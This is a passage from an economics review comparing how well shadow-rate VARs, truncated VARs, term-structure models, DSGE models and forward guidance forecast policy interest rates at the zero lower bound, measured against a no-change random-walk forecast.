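Truncation accounts for most of the gain at short horizons and about a third at two years. The one-year error falls from 0.93 percentage points to 0.64 with truncation and to 0.28 with the shadow rate. Judged by root mean squared error, truncation looks better at three months, with 84 percent of the gain, but useless at two years.

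Truncation made one-year forecasts of the ten-year Treasury yield 29 percent less accurate and two-year forecasts of unemployment 28 percent less accurate, though it improved inflation forecasts. The simple shadow-rate model improved one-year forecasts of the ten-year yield by 17 percent.

The truncated VAR does worse because it predicts lift-off too soon. Carriero and colleagues explain this with a random walk that starts at the bound. Next month's shock is as likely to be positive as negative, so the chance of leaving the bound is 50 percent. If the shock is negative, the simulation resets the rate to the bound and gives it another chance the month after. For independent, symmetric shocks with the same distribution each month, the probability that the rate is above the bound after $k$ months is

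$$1 - \binom{2k}{k}\frac{1}{4^k}$$

whatever the size of the shocks. That is 77 percent after six months and 84 percent after a year. With monthly shocks of 0.2 points, the median forecast drifts up to roughly 0.6 percent in a year, even though a random walk has no upward pull at all. The simulation forgets every negative shock and remembers the positive ones. A shadow rate remembers both.

This flaw comes from cutting the rate off at every step. A forecaster could instead let the linear model run and raise only the finished point forecast to the bound. For a random walk at the bound, that forecast would stay at 0.25 percent at every horizon. The 2021 comparison doesn't include this version, but one of its examples suggests it might have done well. In December 2013, the linear VAR's point forecasts were negative for all of the next 24 months. If raised to the bound, they would have been exactly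 right until the Fed lifted the rate in December 2015. The truncated VAR's forecast from the same date rose steadily and was slightly less accurate than even the linear VAR's uncorrected forecast. The shares in the table may therefore understate how much a simple correction can improve point forecasts of the rate. The correction would improve forecasts of the other variables less, because the negative rates would already have affected them inside the simulation.

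Another shortcut is to replace the funds rate in an ordinary VAR with a published shadow rate, such as the estimates that Leo Krippner, and separately Cynthia Wu and Dora Xia, derive from bond yields. Econometricians object that the VAR then treats an uncertain estimate as data. In the 2021 comparison, the simple shadow-rate VAR had 15 to 24 percent smaller absolute errors than the VARs using published rates up to a year ahead, but only 3 percent smaller errors at two years. The shortcut performed much better than truncation at every horizon. But it had an unfair advantage, because the published shadow rates were estimated from the full sample and so used information that nobody had at the time.

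### The random walk inside the shadow-rate VAR

The shadow-rate VAR is closer to the random walk than it may seem, because Carriero and colleagues also use the random-walk version of the Minnesota prior for interest rates. In the shadow-rate equation, the prior treats lags of the shadow rate as the rate's own lags and pulls the coefficients on past actual rates towards zero. If the prior alone determined the coefficients, the shadow rate would follow a random walk.

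Such a model would make the same point forecast as the random walk whenever the rate is at the bound. If the shadow rate started at −1.5 percent, with monthly shocks of 0.2 points, the median forecast would never leave the bound. The probability of a higher rate would be 0.6 percent after a year and about 4 percent after two. This is the same prior that Huber and Marcellino strengthen by discounting the data, applied here to a different variable.

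The actual forecasts from the 2021 version were close to this. In December 2013 and December 2014, the median forecast was at the bound or just above it for the next two years. Over the whole evaluation period, at least half of the median forecasts at the reported horizons were exactly right. A no-change forecast would have been just as accurate whenever the rate began and ended at the bound, but Carriero and colleagues don't compare their forecasts with those of a random walk.

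The models can differ from the random walk in the timing of lift-off and in what happens afterwards. In the 2021 version's examples, they didn't predict either very well. In December 2015, when the Fed had just raised its target, the shadow-rate VAR predicted a small and late rise. A year later, both it and the truncated VAR underpredicted the increases that followed. In December 2018, both predicted a faster decline over the next nine months than occurred. The stronger reason to prefer a shadow rate is the forecast distribution, which avoids both the random walk's impossible negative rates and the truncated model's premature lift-off.

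### Other censored VARs and the role of volatility

Other economists have reached similar results with related models. Chan and Pfarrhofer (2025), in *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary and Censored Variables*, model interest rates that have a floor together with yes-or-no variables, such as whether the US economy is in recession. The VAR describes an unrestricted counterpart of each restricted variable. Without the yes-or-no variables, the model has the same structure as the simple shadow-rate VAR. They found that treating interest rates as censored especially improved the VARs' forecasts of short-term rates. Allowing volatility to change over time also tended to improve forecasts, particularly after 2000.

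Volatility affects the estimated shadow rate itself. Suppose the predictors imply a shadow rate of exactly 0.25 percent in a month when the funds rate was at the bound. The shock must then have been zero or negative, and its average size depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$E[s_t \mid s_t \le 0.25] = 0.25 - 0.80\,\sigma$$

Under the same economic conditions, the expected shadow rate is 0.09 percent with a $\sigma$ of 0.2 points and −0.55 percent with a $\sigma$ of 1 point. A lower shadow rate delays the predicted lift-off, but the larger shocks make an early lift-off more likely.

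The two groups model this volatility differently. Chan and Pfarrhofer multiply the variances of all the shocks by one common factor, which keeps large models manageable. The extreme movements in unemployment and output during the pandemic would tend to raise this factor, widening the distribution of the shadow rate along with those of the other variables. Carriero and colleagues let the variance of each equation's shocks change separately, so uncertainty about the policy rate can fall during a long stay at the bound while other variables remain volatile.

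Tim Oliver Berg (2017) compared the forecast accuracy of several ways of putting the bound into an 18-variable Bayesian VAR. Carriero and colleagues place his paper among the studies that censor the predicted rate but don't use past shadow rates as predictors. In such a model, shadow rates of −3 percent and 0.20 percent both enter next month's forecast as the bound. Unemployment and inflation can still help the model predict that lift-off is far away, but the past policy rate no longer does.

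### Shadow rates that depend on the model

The main objection to the approach is that nobody can check the estimated shadow rate. Different models give very different answers, as the lowest estimates for the two periods at the bound show:

| Model | Interest rates included | Lowest estimate, 2009–2015 | Lowest estimate, 2020–2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, 2021 version | 3 | −1.7% (late 2011) | −0.9% (May 2020) |
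| Simple, 2023 version | 6 | −2.1% (mid-2013) | −2.7% (May 2020) |
| General, 2025 version | 1 | −0.7% (2009) | −1.75% (first year of the pandemic) |
| Restricted, 2025 version | 6 | Just below −2% (2011 and 2013) | −3.4% (August 2020) |

The 2021 estimates use data only up to September 2020. Even within one version, the estimates differ considerably. In the non-structural model with one interest rate, the shadow rate was below −2 percent by 2010, soon after it had reached its lowest point of −0.7 percent in the general model. When Carriero and colleagues removed bond yields from the simple model in 2023, the estimated shadow rate became much more negative between 2009 and 2013 and varied more from month to month.

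Agreement with outside evidence can also be misleading. In 2021, Carriero and colleagues noted that their shadow-rate estimate for September 2020, about −0.4 percent, was broadly in line with common policy-rate rules. The Cleveland Fed's median from seven such rules was −0.5 percent for the fourth quarter of 2020 and −0.7 percent for the first three quarters of 2021. The restricted model later put the shadow rate for August 2020 about three percentage points lower, so the same comparison would no longer support it.

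In the autoregression from the start of this section, the median funds rate would rise above the bound after six months if the shadow rate started at −0.7 percent, and after thirteen months if it started at −2 percent. The table understates the uncertainty facing a forecaster working at the time, because these estimates use the whole sample. Estimates that use only the data up to each month follow a similar path but are less precise.

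The general and non-structural models forecast the funds rate almost equally well from 2010 to 2017, even though their shadow rates differed by more than a percentage point. While lift-off is far away, any sufficiently negative shadow rate gives the same median forecast. The exact level of the shadow rate begins to matter as lift-off approaches, which happened only once in those eight years.

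## The case for economic theory and outside expectations

The past behaviour of a policy rate contains almost no information about when it will leave the bound. The federal funds rate looked much the same in December 2010 as in December 2012, but lift-off was five years away on the first date and three on the second. Between those dates, bond yields moved every day with investors' views about future policy, unemployment fell, and the Federal Reserve announced how long it expected to keep the rate near zero. Forecasters who use such evidence accept that a no-change forecast can be right for years, but they object that it gives no warning of when the rate will move.

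The case for economic theory and outside expectations is strongest for bond yield models that impose the lower bound and include unemployment and inflation. It is weaker for structural models of the whole economy, whose policy-rate forecasts were either too high or taken from the markets. Surveys and market prices often predicted that rates would leave the bound earlier than they did.

### Expectations in bond prices

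Suppose a one-year bond yields 0.2 percent a year and a two-year bond 0.5 percent. An investor who borrows for one year and lends for two locks in an interest rate of about 0.8 percent for the second year, which economists call the forward rate. If everyone knew that the one-year rate would be 0.3 percent a year from now, this trade would earn half a percentage point without risk, and investors would repeat it until prices changed. Term-structure models rule out such riskless profits, so all yields must follow from the same assumptions about how the short rate might move and how much investors want to be paid for risk.

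In the standard version, a few factors $X_t$, such as the level and slope of the yield curve, follow a VAR, and the short rate is a linear function of them. A bond that repays one dollar after $m$ months has the price

$$P_t^m = E_t^Q\left[\exp\left(-\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} i_{t+k}\right)\right], \qquad i_t = \delta_0 + \delta_1' X_t$$

The $Q$ marks risk-neutral probabilities, which give extra weight to the outcomes investors fear and so reproduce market prices. A second VAR, with the same factors but different coefficients, describes how rates actually tend to move. A forecaster can therefore calculate both the path the market has priced in and a real-world forecast.

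The standard version has normally distributed shocks, so it allows rates below zero, as a linear VAR does. It can also price a bond that repays one dollar at more than a dollar, which nobody would pay if they could hold cash instead. Both problems go away if the factors determine a shadow rate and the short rate is set to the larger of zero and that rate. A bond's price is then what it would be in a world without cash, minus the value of an option to buy the bond for a dollar.

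This makes prices harder to calculate. Christensen and Rudebusch (2013), in *Modeling Yields at the Zero Lower Bound*, use an approximation by Leo Krippner. With $f$ for the forward rate in a world without cash and $\omega$ for the uncertainty about the future shadow rate, the actual forward rate is

$$f\,\Phi(f/\omega) + \omega\,\phi(f/\omega)$$

which has the same form as the earlier formula for the expected actual rate, with a bound of zero. If $f$ is −0.5 percent and $\omega$ is 1 point, the forward rate is 0.20 percent, although the single most likely value of the short rate is zero. In a check against 50,000 simulated paths, Christensen and Rudebusch found that the approximation changed ten-year yields by less than 0.02 percentage points on average.

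### Yields alone, and yields with unemployment

Bauer and Rudebusch (2015), in *Monetary Policy Expectations at the Zero Lower Bound*, tested how much the floor and macroeconomic data each add. They used two pairs of models, each with a standard model and a shadow-rate version. One pair uses three yield-curve factors, and the other uses two yield-curve factors, core inflation and the unemployment gap (unemployment minus an estimate of its normal level). They estimated the standard models on data from January 1985 to December 2007 and used the same coefficients in the shadow-rate versions, so any difference within a pair comes from the floor alone.

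The standard models often predicted negative short rates. Between December 2008 and December 2014, the one with macroeconomic data did so at some horizon in 62 of 73 months, and the negative stretch lasted a year and a half on average. Bauer and Rudebusch replaced these negative values with zero before scoring the forecasts. The table shows mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate made from December 2008 to December 2012.

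| Data | Treatment of the bound | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yields only | Negative forecasts set to zero | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| Yields only | Shadow rate | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Yields, unemployment, inflation | Negative forecasts set to zero | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Yields, unemployment, inflation | Shadow rate | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

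Macroeconomic data helped more than the shadow rate, except at six months. At one year, adding a shadow rate to the yields-only model cut the error by 57 percent, while adding unemployment and inflation cut it by 83 percent. The bill rate was close to zero and no forecast could go below it, so the large errors in the first two rows must have come from forecasts that were too high. Bauer and Rudebusch explain that short-term yields lose much of their information at the floor. High unemployment and low inflation still showed that the Fed was unlikely to raise rates soon.

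These results also cover a simple correction that Carriero and colleagues did not test in 2021, which raises only the finished linear forecast to the bound. With macroeconomic data in the model, this correction was as good as a shadow rate for forecasts up to a year ahead, so a forecaster who only needs the policy rate for the next few quarters may not need a shadow rate. At longer horizons, the shadow rate reduced the error relative to the correction by 16 percent at eighteen months and 46 percent at two years, and both differences are statistically significant.

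The best model's errors of 0.06 to 0.12 points are less impressive than they look. Every forecast came due by December 2014, a year before lift-off, and Bauer and Rudebusch don't compare their models with a no-change forecast. Treasury bill rates were often within a few hundredths of a point of zero in those years, so forecasting zero every month would probably have done about as well. Bauer and Rudebusch also chose their preferred model partly because of these results. The table does show, however, that a model with pre-crisis coefficients, never fitted to a stay at the bound, could predict that the rate would remain there for two years.

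### Dating lift-off

A term-structure model can also estimate when rates will first rise, which a no-change forecast can't. Bauer and Rudebusch simulated 10,000 paths of the shadow rate from the end of December 2012, using the probabilities implied by market prices. They counted lift-off as the month when the shadow rate rose above 0.25 percent and stayed there for a year. The median was 33 months ahead, and the middle half of the simulations ranged from 23 to 52 months. A simpler estimate, the month when the most likely path crossed 0.25 percent, gave 34 months. The Fed raised its target in December 2015, 36 months after the simulations' starting point.

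Market commentators more often looked for the month when the forward curve crossed 0.25 percent. On the same day, this method gave 22 months, or October 2014, more than a year too early. Forward rates are averages over possible outcomes, which near the bound include large rises but no falls. With an $\omega$ of 1 point, the forward rate reaches 0.25 percent when the expected shadow rate is still about −0.35 percent. Much of the apparent error in market forecasts at the bound may therefore come from how forecasters read them.

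The forecast came within three months of the actual date partly by luck, since the middle half of its distribution covers almost two and a half years. But the model also did well on other dates. From 2009 to about mid-2012, its real-world forecasts, which draw directly on unemployment and inflation, put lift-off later than market prices, most professional forecasts and the Fed's own guidance did. Bauer and Rudebusch call these estimates more reasonable with hindsight, and the eventual lift-off date supports this view.

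The model overestimated how quickly rates would rise after lift-off, though by less than the primary dealers, the banks that trade directly with the Fed. It generally predicted an increase of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the two years after lift-off, and slightly less than 1.5 in its last forecast, from December 2014. The dealers expected 2 to 2.5 points. The Fed raised its target by 1.25 points between December 2015 and December 2017, including the first rise.

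Lift-off dates also avoid the main objection to shadow rates, which is that different models give very different values. When Bauer and Rudebusch moved the assumed floor between 0 and 0.25 percent in steps of 0.05, the estimated shadow rate changed greatly but the estimated lift-off dates hardly changed. For forecasting, the current level of the shadow rate matters less than the path the model predicts from it.

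They admit an important weakness in their model, which assumes that the economy and the bond market work the same way at the bound as they did before. A structural change would affect a model with four factors and dozens of coefficients more than it would affect a no-change forecast.

### A perfect score for the random walk

Christensen and Rudebusch include the random walk among the forecasts they compare. Their own models use only yields. They re-estimated these models every week from January 1995 to December 2012, 939 times, with data available at the time. The table shows root mean squared errors, in percentage points, for the Fed's target rate. The fourth forecast comes from a model by Don Kim and Jonathan Wright, which Federal Reserve staff update. It does not account for the zero lower bound, but it uses survey forecasts of the Treasury bill rate along with bond yields.

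| Forecast | 1995–2008, 6 months | 1995–2008, 12 months | At the bound, 6 months | At the bound, 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random walk | 0.94 | 1.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Standard model | 0.72 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Shadow-rate model | 0.70 | 1.37 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Kim–Wright model | 0.70 | 1.33 | 0.36 | 0.94 |

At the bound, the random walk's forecasts were all exactly right because the target hadn't changed by the time the last ones came due in December 2012. No model can beat an error of zero, so these columns can only show how much error a richer model adds. The shadow-rate model added the least, with one-year errors 41 percent smaller than the standard model's.

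Before rates reached the zero lower bound, the random walk was the least accurate of the four methods. The shadow-rate model's errors were 26 percent smaller than the random walk's at six months and 18 percent smaller at one year. Over the two periods together, they were still 25 and 17 percent smaller, because the large misses of 2001 and 2008 dominate the squared errors. This is the best argument for the shadow-rate model despite the random walk's perfect score. A shadow-rate model behaves like a standard one when rates are high, so Christensen and Rudebusch recommend using it all the time, which spares forecasters from deciding when to switch methods.

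The Kim–Wright results suggest that outside expectations can make forecasts worse. The model's one-year forecasts at the bound were too high by an average of 0.93 points, even though it had the unfair advantage of coefficients estimated from the full sample. That average is almost as large as the root mean squared error, so nearly all the forecasts must have been too high by a similar amount. The standard model, which also ignores the bound but uses no survey data, had errors a third as large. The two models differ in other ways, but a likely reason for Kim–Wright's larger errors is that the survey panel kept expecting rates to rise within a year.

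### Policy rules with a floor

Central banks also use structural models to forecast, mostly dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. The equations of a DSGE model describe households and firms that plan ahead, and a rule for the central bank. A typical rule with a floor is

$$i_t = \max\left(b,\; \rho\, i_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\left[\bar{\imath} + a(\pi_t - \pi^*) + c\,y_t\right]\right)$$

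where $\bar{\imath}$ is the normal level of the rate, $\pi^*$ the inflation target and $y_t$ the gap between output and its normal level. The difference from a shadow-rate VAR is that people in the model know about the floor. If they expect a long stay at the bound, they change their spending today, which in turn affects how long the stay lasts.

The forecaster therefore has to solve for the length of the stay at the zero bound and the path of the economy together. One method starts with a guess, say six quarters, and works backwards from the seventh, when the policy rule applies again, to find what people would do in each earlier quarter. If the rule would have set a rate above the floor before the six quarters were over, the guess was too long, and the forecaster tries a shorter one. If the central bank has announced how long it will keep the rate at zero, the forecaster can use that number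 instead of a guess. Kulish, Morley and Robinson estimate the expected length of the stay from the data.

In *The Empirical Implications of the Interest-Rate Lower Bound*, Gust, López-Salido and colleagues (2016) solve the model without linear approximations, which is more exact but much slower. They conclude that the bound worsened the US recession and slowed the recovery, contrary to Debortoli and colleagues' findings.

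The New York Fed made its model's forecast of the funds rate match market expectations. Following Del Negro and Schorfheide's *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, it did this by adding anticipated shocks to the policy rule, which are departures from the rule that people learn about several quarters in advance. For example, if the rule implies a rate of 1 percent a year from now and the market expects 0.25 percent, the model needs an anticipated shock of about −0.75 percentage points. In practice, the shock has to be somewhat larger, because news of a lower future rate raises spending now and the rule responds to that increase.

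This keeps the forecast above the floor, since market expectations already take the floor into account, but it leaves the model with no policy-rate forecast of its own. For this reason, *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018) left out the funds rate when it evaluated the bank's forecasts from March 2011 to March 2016. *The NY Fed DGSE model* (Del Negro, Dogra and colleagues, 2023) extended the evaluation to 2023 but again scored only growth and inflation.

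Some indirect evidence suggests that the structure was useful. Cai and colleagues found that the model's growth forecasts were about as accurate as those of private forecasters and better than those of Fed policymakers, especially three years ahead. They attribute this to the model's financial frictions, which limit borrowing by indebted firms and so imply a slow recovery after a financial crisis. A slow recovery was also a good reason to expect a late lift-off. The model might have predicted a late lift-off if the bank had let the policy rule and the floor determine the rate, but we can't tell from the published scores.

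### The Riksbank's forecasts in real time

*Real-Time Forecasting for Monetary Policy Analysis* (Iversen, Laséen and colleagues, 2016) uses the forecasts that Riksbank staff showed the bank's board before 40 policy decisions from February 2007 to December 2013. It compares DSGE and Bayesian VAR forecasts of the repo rate, Sweden's policy rate, with the path that the board then published and with market forward rates, at horizons from three to twelve quarters.

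The Bayesian VAR was more accurate than the DSGE model and the board's published path at every horizon. Since 2010, forward rates had also been more accurate than those two, and only slightly less accurate than the VAR. The DSGE model's and the board's forecasts were both much too high at long horizons. The DSGE model's forecasts returned fairly quickly to a long-run level of slightly more than 4 percent, but the repo rate never rose above 2 percent after December 2008. It was 0.25 percent in September 2009, rose back to 2 percent, then fell to 0.75 percent by December 2013 and zero by October 2014.

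The Riksbank's VAR includes a prior on the long-run average of each variable, which should pull forecasts up when rates are low. The pull was so slow that the VAR's repo rate forecasts stayed closer to recent rates than the other models' did, and they were the most accurate. This is consistent with the argument for near-random-walk forecasts, but Iversen and colleagues don't report a no-change forecast for the repo rate. They do report one for the exchange rate, and beyond four quarters it was less accurate than nearly all the other forecasts because the currency was gaining value.

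Defenders of the DSGE model point out that, for much of the period, the bank used coefficients estimated on data that ended in mid-2008, while it re-estimated the VAR before every decision. From 2010, the DSGE model also forecast the repo rate more accurately when staff replaced its own forecasts of foreign interest rates with the bank's better forecasts, which were lower. The same change made little difference to the VAR.

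Another answer is that the DSGE model had a different purpose. The board's published repo-rate forecasts followed it more closely than the VAR, despite the VAR's better record. Iversen and colleagues think this was because staff could trace the DSGE forecasts to specific economic shocks and use those shocks to explain them. Inflation in the model also returned to the 2 percent target, as the board intended. These are reasons to keep the model for choosing a policy, but they don't make its forecasts more accurate.

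The strongest defence concerns the long-run level of interest rates. *Forecasts and narratives for the policy rate in a macroeconomic model*, a 2025 Riksbank memo, attributes most of the systematic errors after the financial crisis to a misjudged trend in real interest rates, which fell for decades. If that is right, the errors came mostly from one assumption, which a model with a changing trend could correct. But Clements and Hendry describe this same error, and a no-change forecast avoids it without an estimate of the trend.

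### Guidance and early lift-off dates

In August 2011, the Federal Open Market Committee gave forecasters another source of information by announcing that it expected to keep the funds rate near zero at least until mid-2013. It moved that date later twice in the next thirteen months. Economists call such statements forward guidance.

| Statement | Near zero at least until | Months from the statement to that date | Months from the statement to lift-off |
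| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2011 | Mid-2013 | 22 | 52 |
| January 2012 | Late 2014 | About 34 | 47 |
| September 2012 | Mid-2015 | 33 | 39 |

All three of the Fed's dates proved correct as minimum periods for keeping rates near zero. As predictions of when rates would rise, the first was two and a half years too early and the last was half a year too early. In December 2012, the committee replaced the dates with conditions for keeping rates near zero, including unemployment above 6.5 percent. Unemployment fell below that level in April 2014, and the Fed waited another twenty months before raising rates.

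Guidance changed expectations at once. In August 2011, Bauer and Rudebusch's estimate of the lift-off date priced into bonds moved substantially later. It stayed close to the dates that primary dealers gave in the New York Fed's survey, which asks for the most likely quarter of the first rise. Before then, market participants often expected the bound to last only a few more quarters, according to research by Eric Swanson and John Williams that Kulish and colleagues cite. The forecasting firm Macroeconomic Advisers avoided this mistake in 2009, when it predicted a much later lift-off than market prices implied.

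Within the announced period, guidance and the random walk give the same point forecast, so guidance mainly adds a reason to believe it. In August 2011, a forecaster who trusted the committee could narrow the forecast distribution for the next 22 months and override any VAR that predicted a rise. The past series alone gave no basis for treating those months differently from later ones.

Guidance can also make a standard term-structure model's forecasts worse. Christensen and Rudebusch found that their standard model's one-year forecasts deteriorated visibly only after August 2011, nearly three years after the Fed reached the bound. The Fed's guidance that month pushed longer-term yields closer to zero, where the floor began to affect them too. By the end of 2012, the option to hold cash was adding 0.8 percentage points to the five-year yield, according to their shadow-rate model. That model's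 forecasts were also much closer to the rates implied by federal funds futures, contracts that pay according to the future funds rate. From 2007 to 2012, the typical gap at one year was 0.47 points, compared with 0.89 for the standard model. But matching futures doesn't make a forecast accurate, since any rise they implied before December 2015 didn't happen.

Futures and forward rates also include a risk premium. Iversen and colleagues subtracted a hundredth of a percentage point for each month ahead to remove it. Christensen and Rudebusch made no adjustment, arguing that the premium was close to zero after August 2011. The choice hardly matters at horizons of a few months, but at two or three years it can change the estimated lift-off date.

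From 2010, the Riksbank's published path for its own policy rate was a less accurate forecast than market prices. The path is partly a policy instrument, because the board chose it to bring inflation back to 2 percent. Iversen and colleagues still consider it fair to evaluate the path as a forecast, since the bank presents it as the average of the possible outcomes. The board overestimated inflation in the same years, so it also overestimated how high the rate would need to be.

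During the Fed's second stay at the bound, guidance led forecasters to err in the other direction. In September 2020, the Fed promised to keep rates near zero for an extended period, which forecasters took to mean until early 2023. The New York Fed's economists replaced the policy rule in their DSGE model with one that responds to average inflation over time, and chose its coefficients to make it consistent with the promise. In such models, a promise about distant rates tends to have an implausibly large effect on spending today, so they assumed that people would only gradually believe the new rule. Then inflation surged, and the Fed raised rates in March 2022. Both the promise and a no-change forecast made in September 2020 implied a rate near zero at the end of 2022, but the target range was 4.25 to 4.5 percent by then.

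## Comparisons with the random walk itself

A forecaster deciding whether to use a richer model needs to compare its errors with those of the random walk's no-change forecast. The coarsened VAR papers, the shadow-rate VAR papers, and Bauer and Rudebusch's study of bond yields do not include that comparison. In studies that do, the richer models are often more accurate at horizons of a few months. At horizons of a year or more, the random walk has been more accurate in samples dominated by near-zero rates, but usually less accurate for short-term rates in other samples.

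### A trend, a cycle and a shadow rate

Johannsen and Mertens (2018), in *A time series model of interest rates with the effective lower bound*, split the short-term interest rate into slow trends and a cycle. They use quarterly US data since 1960 on inflation, the output gap, the three-month Treasury bill rate and three longer Treasury yields. As in the other shadow-rate models, the actual rate is the larger of 0.25 percent and the shadow rate, which here has three parts:

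$$s_t = \bar{\pi}_t + \bar{r}_t + \tilde{s}_t$$

where $\bar{\pi}_t$ is trend inflation, $\bar{r}_t$ the trend real interest rate and $\tilde{s}_t$ the cyclical gap. Both trends follow random walks. The gaps of all six variables follow a VAR with two lags and changing shock variances, and they fade over time. Longer yields share the shadow rate's trend, apart from a constant premium, so they help to locate the trend while the bill rate is stuck.

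If every movement in the rate came from the trends, the model's best forecast would be no change. Its forecast differs from the random walk's when it attributes part of a low rate to the cycle, because it then predicts a recovery. As in the earlier shadow-rate example, the predicted rise begins only once the shadow rate is back above the bound.

Johannsen and Mertens re-estimated the model every quarter and scored its forecasts made from early 2009 to early 2017. They compared these with forecasts from the random walk and the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table shows root mean squared errors for the bill rate in percentage points. The last two columns are approximate because they are the published ratios multiplied by the model's errors.

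| Quarters ahead | Trend-and-cycle model | Survey | Random walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.89 | – | 0.14 |

By this measure, the model was more accurate than the random walk up to three quarters ahead, but the differences were at most a few hundredths of a point and not statistically significant. From four quarters on, the random walk was clearly better, and at two years the model's error was more than six times as large. Against a second version of the model, which used an unemployment gap instead of the output gap, the random walk was already more accurate at three quarters.

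At two years, the model's mean absolute error (0.83) is almost as large as its root mean squared error (0.89), so nearly all of its forecasts must have been too high by a similar amount. One likely reason is that Johannsen and Mertens estimate that the trend real rate fell by only about half a point after the mid-1990s, while other well-known estimates dropped markedly around the financial crisis. In their model, near-zero rates were therefore mostly cyclical, so it forecast a recovery. Its shadow rate was also less negative than the estimates by Krippner and by Wu and Xia, and it reached its lowest point in 2009, much earlier than theirs. Both differences tend to make the predicted lift-off earlier.

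The choice of period helped the random walk. The data end in mid-2017, which leaves 26 two-year forecasts. Of these, 19 came due before the quarter of lift-off and the other seven before the Fed had raised rates very far. Johannsen and Mertens point out that their data contain only one stay at the bound and that it lasted longer than most forecasters expected. When they extended the evaluation back to 1985, their model and the random walk were about equally accurate overall.

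The survey's respondents had more recent information than the model, because they answer in the middle of a quarter and Johannsen and Mertens date their answers to the previous quarter so as not to favour the model. This explains the survey's tiny error one quarter ahead. At three to five quarters, its errors were 25 to 30 percent larger than the model's, though not significantly so. At four and five quarters, they were two to three times as large as the random walk's. Professional judgement about the economy, at least as the survey averages it, did not help to predict the bill rate a year ahead in those years.

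Johannsen and Mertens also compare their model with Wu and Xia's shadow-rate term-structure model. Wu and Xia's errors for the short rate were 32 percent smaller than theirs one quarter ahead, 44 percent larger five quarters ahead and 6 percent smaller eight quarters ahead. None of these differences is significant, so leaving out the restrictions of bond-pricing theory did not clearly make Johannsen and Mertens's forecasts worse.

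In the journal version of *A Time‐Series Model of Interest Rates with the Effective Lower Bound*, Johannsen and Mertens (2021) call their interest-rate forecasts "competitive". That seems fair for the comparison with Wu and Xia and for the longer sample, but it is generous for forecasts of the bill rate made a year or more ahead after 2008.

The random walk's lead may also be less statistically significant than it appears. Johannsen and Mertens report that it is significant at the 1 percent level at five and eight quarters, using the Diebold–Mariano test with the usual thresholds. Shin and Schor (2026) show in *ForeComp* that the usual versions of this test give significant results too often in short samples, mainly because they underestimate how long forecast errors stay correlated. In one example, they compare the survey's estimates of current output growth with a no-change forecast over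 40 quarters. The difference is significant under three standard versions of the test but not under four versions designed for short samples.

One of those alternatives takes more correlations into account and raises the 5 percent threshold. If $b$ is the number of lags divided by the number of forecasts, the threshold is approximately

$$1.96 + 2.97\,b + 0.42\,b^2 - 0.53\,b^3$$

For 26 forecasts, the recommended number of lags for the alternative test is seven, and its 5 percent threshold is about 2.8. A test statistic of 2.6 would be significant at the 1 percent level under the usual test but not at the 5 percent level under the alternative. The alternative also estimates the standard error differently, which would change the statistic, so the random walk's two-year lead might still be significant.

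### A prior from bond-pricing theory

In *No-arbitrage priors, drifting volatilities, and the term structure of interest rates*, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2021) forecast Treasury yields with a Bayesian VAR whose prior comes from a term-structure model. They use monthly yields from 1985 onward at nine maturities, ranging from one month to ten years.

The prior works like adding $\gamma T$ months of artificial data to $T$ months of real data and estimating the VAR on both. The artificial data have the averages and correlations that the theoretical model implies, so the VAR moves closer to that model as $\gamma$ grows. Carriero and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ along with the other parameters and get about 0.36 for the full sample, or about 36 artificial months for every 100 real ones. They handle the bound with Johannsen and Mertens's method, but set the bound at zero.

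In forecasts for 1995 to 2018, the root mean squared error for the one-month yield was 16 percent lower than the random walk's one month ahead, 14 percent lower three months ahead and 9 percent lower a year ahead. The gains up to three months ahead were statistically significant. For the three-month yield, the gains were only 3 to 6 percent and never significant. For maturities of a year or more, the random walk was as good or slightly better.

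The gain for the one-month yield probably overstates what the method could do for a policy rate, because the Fed's target lacks the temporary movements found in that yield. At a one-month horizon, the random walk's error was 0.28 points for the one-month yield and 0.20 for the three-month yield, but at a one-year horizon both errors were about 1.25 points. Much of the extra monthly movement in the one-month yield must therefore have reversed quickly. A VAR that includes the three-month yield can predict some of that reversal, while a no-change forecast carries the temporary movement forward.

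Carriero and colleagues also estimated the same VAR with a Minnesota-type prior, which is centred on the random walk. Their results are the nearest substitute for the comparison with the random walk that Huber and Marcellino left out. The VAR's errors were 5 to 9 percent lower than the random walk's for both short yields at horizons of up to three months. At a year, its errors matched the random walk's for the one-month yield and were 3 percent higher for the three-month yield. Estimating the VAR on the data therefore improved on the prior at short horizons but added nothing useful at a year. But most of these forecasts were for years when rates were well above zero, and the VAR included the bound and changing volatility, which Huber and Marcellino's does not.

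Bond-pricing theory contributed little to forecast accuracy. A third prior kept the assumption that a few common factors drive all yields but dropped the restrictions that rule out riskless profits. It performed at least as well as the full theory for most forecasts of the two short yields. Its one-year forecast error for the one-month yield was 14 percent below the random walk's, compared with 9 percent below under the full theory.

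The density forecasts look even better, with average log scores 0.45 and 0.30 higher than the random walk's for the one- and three-month yields at the one-month horizon. But the random walk's distribution used a single variance for the whole estimation sample, so it would have been much too wide near zero, as explained earlier. A random walk with changing volatility would have been a more demanding benchmark.

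Carriero and colleagues do not score the years at the bound separately, but they plot the ratio of the VAR's forecast error to the random walk's as the evaluation sample grows. For one-month-ahead forecasts of the three-month yield, this ratio was about 0.6 for several years before the financial crisis and then rose to just below one. It is 0.97 for the whole period, so the VAR must have been less accurate than the random walk from the crisis onwards, unless the months before it account for less than about a tenth of the random walk's total squared error.

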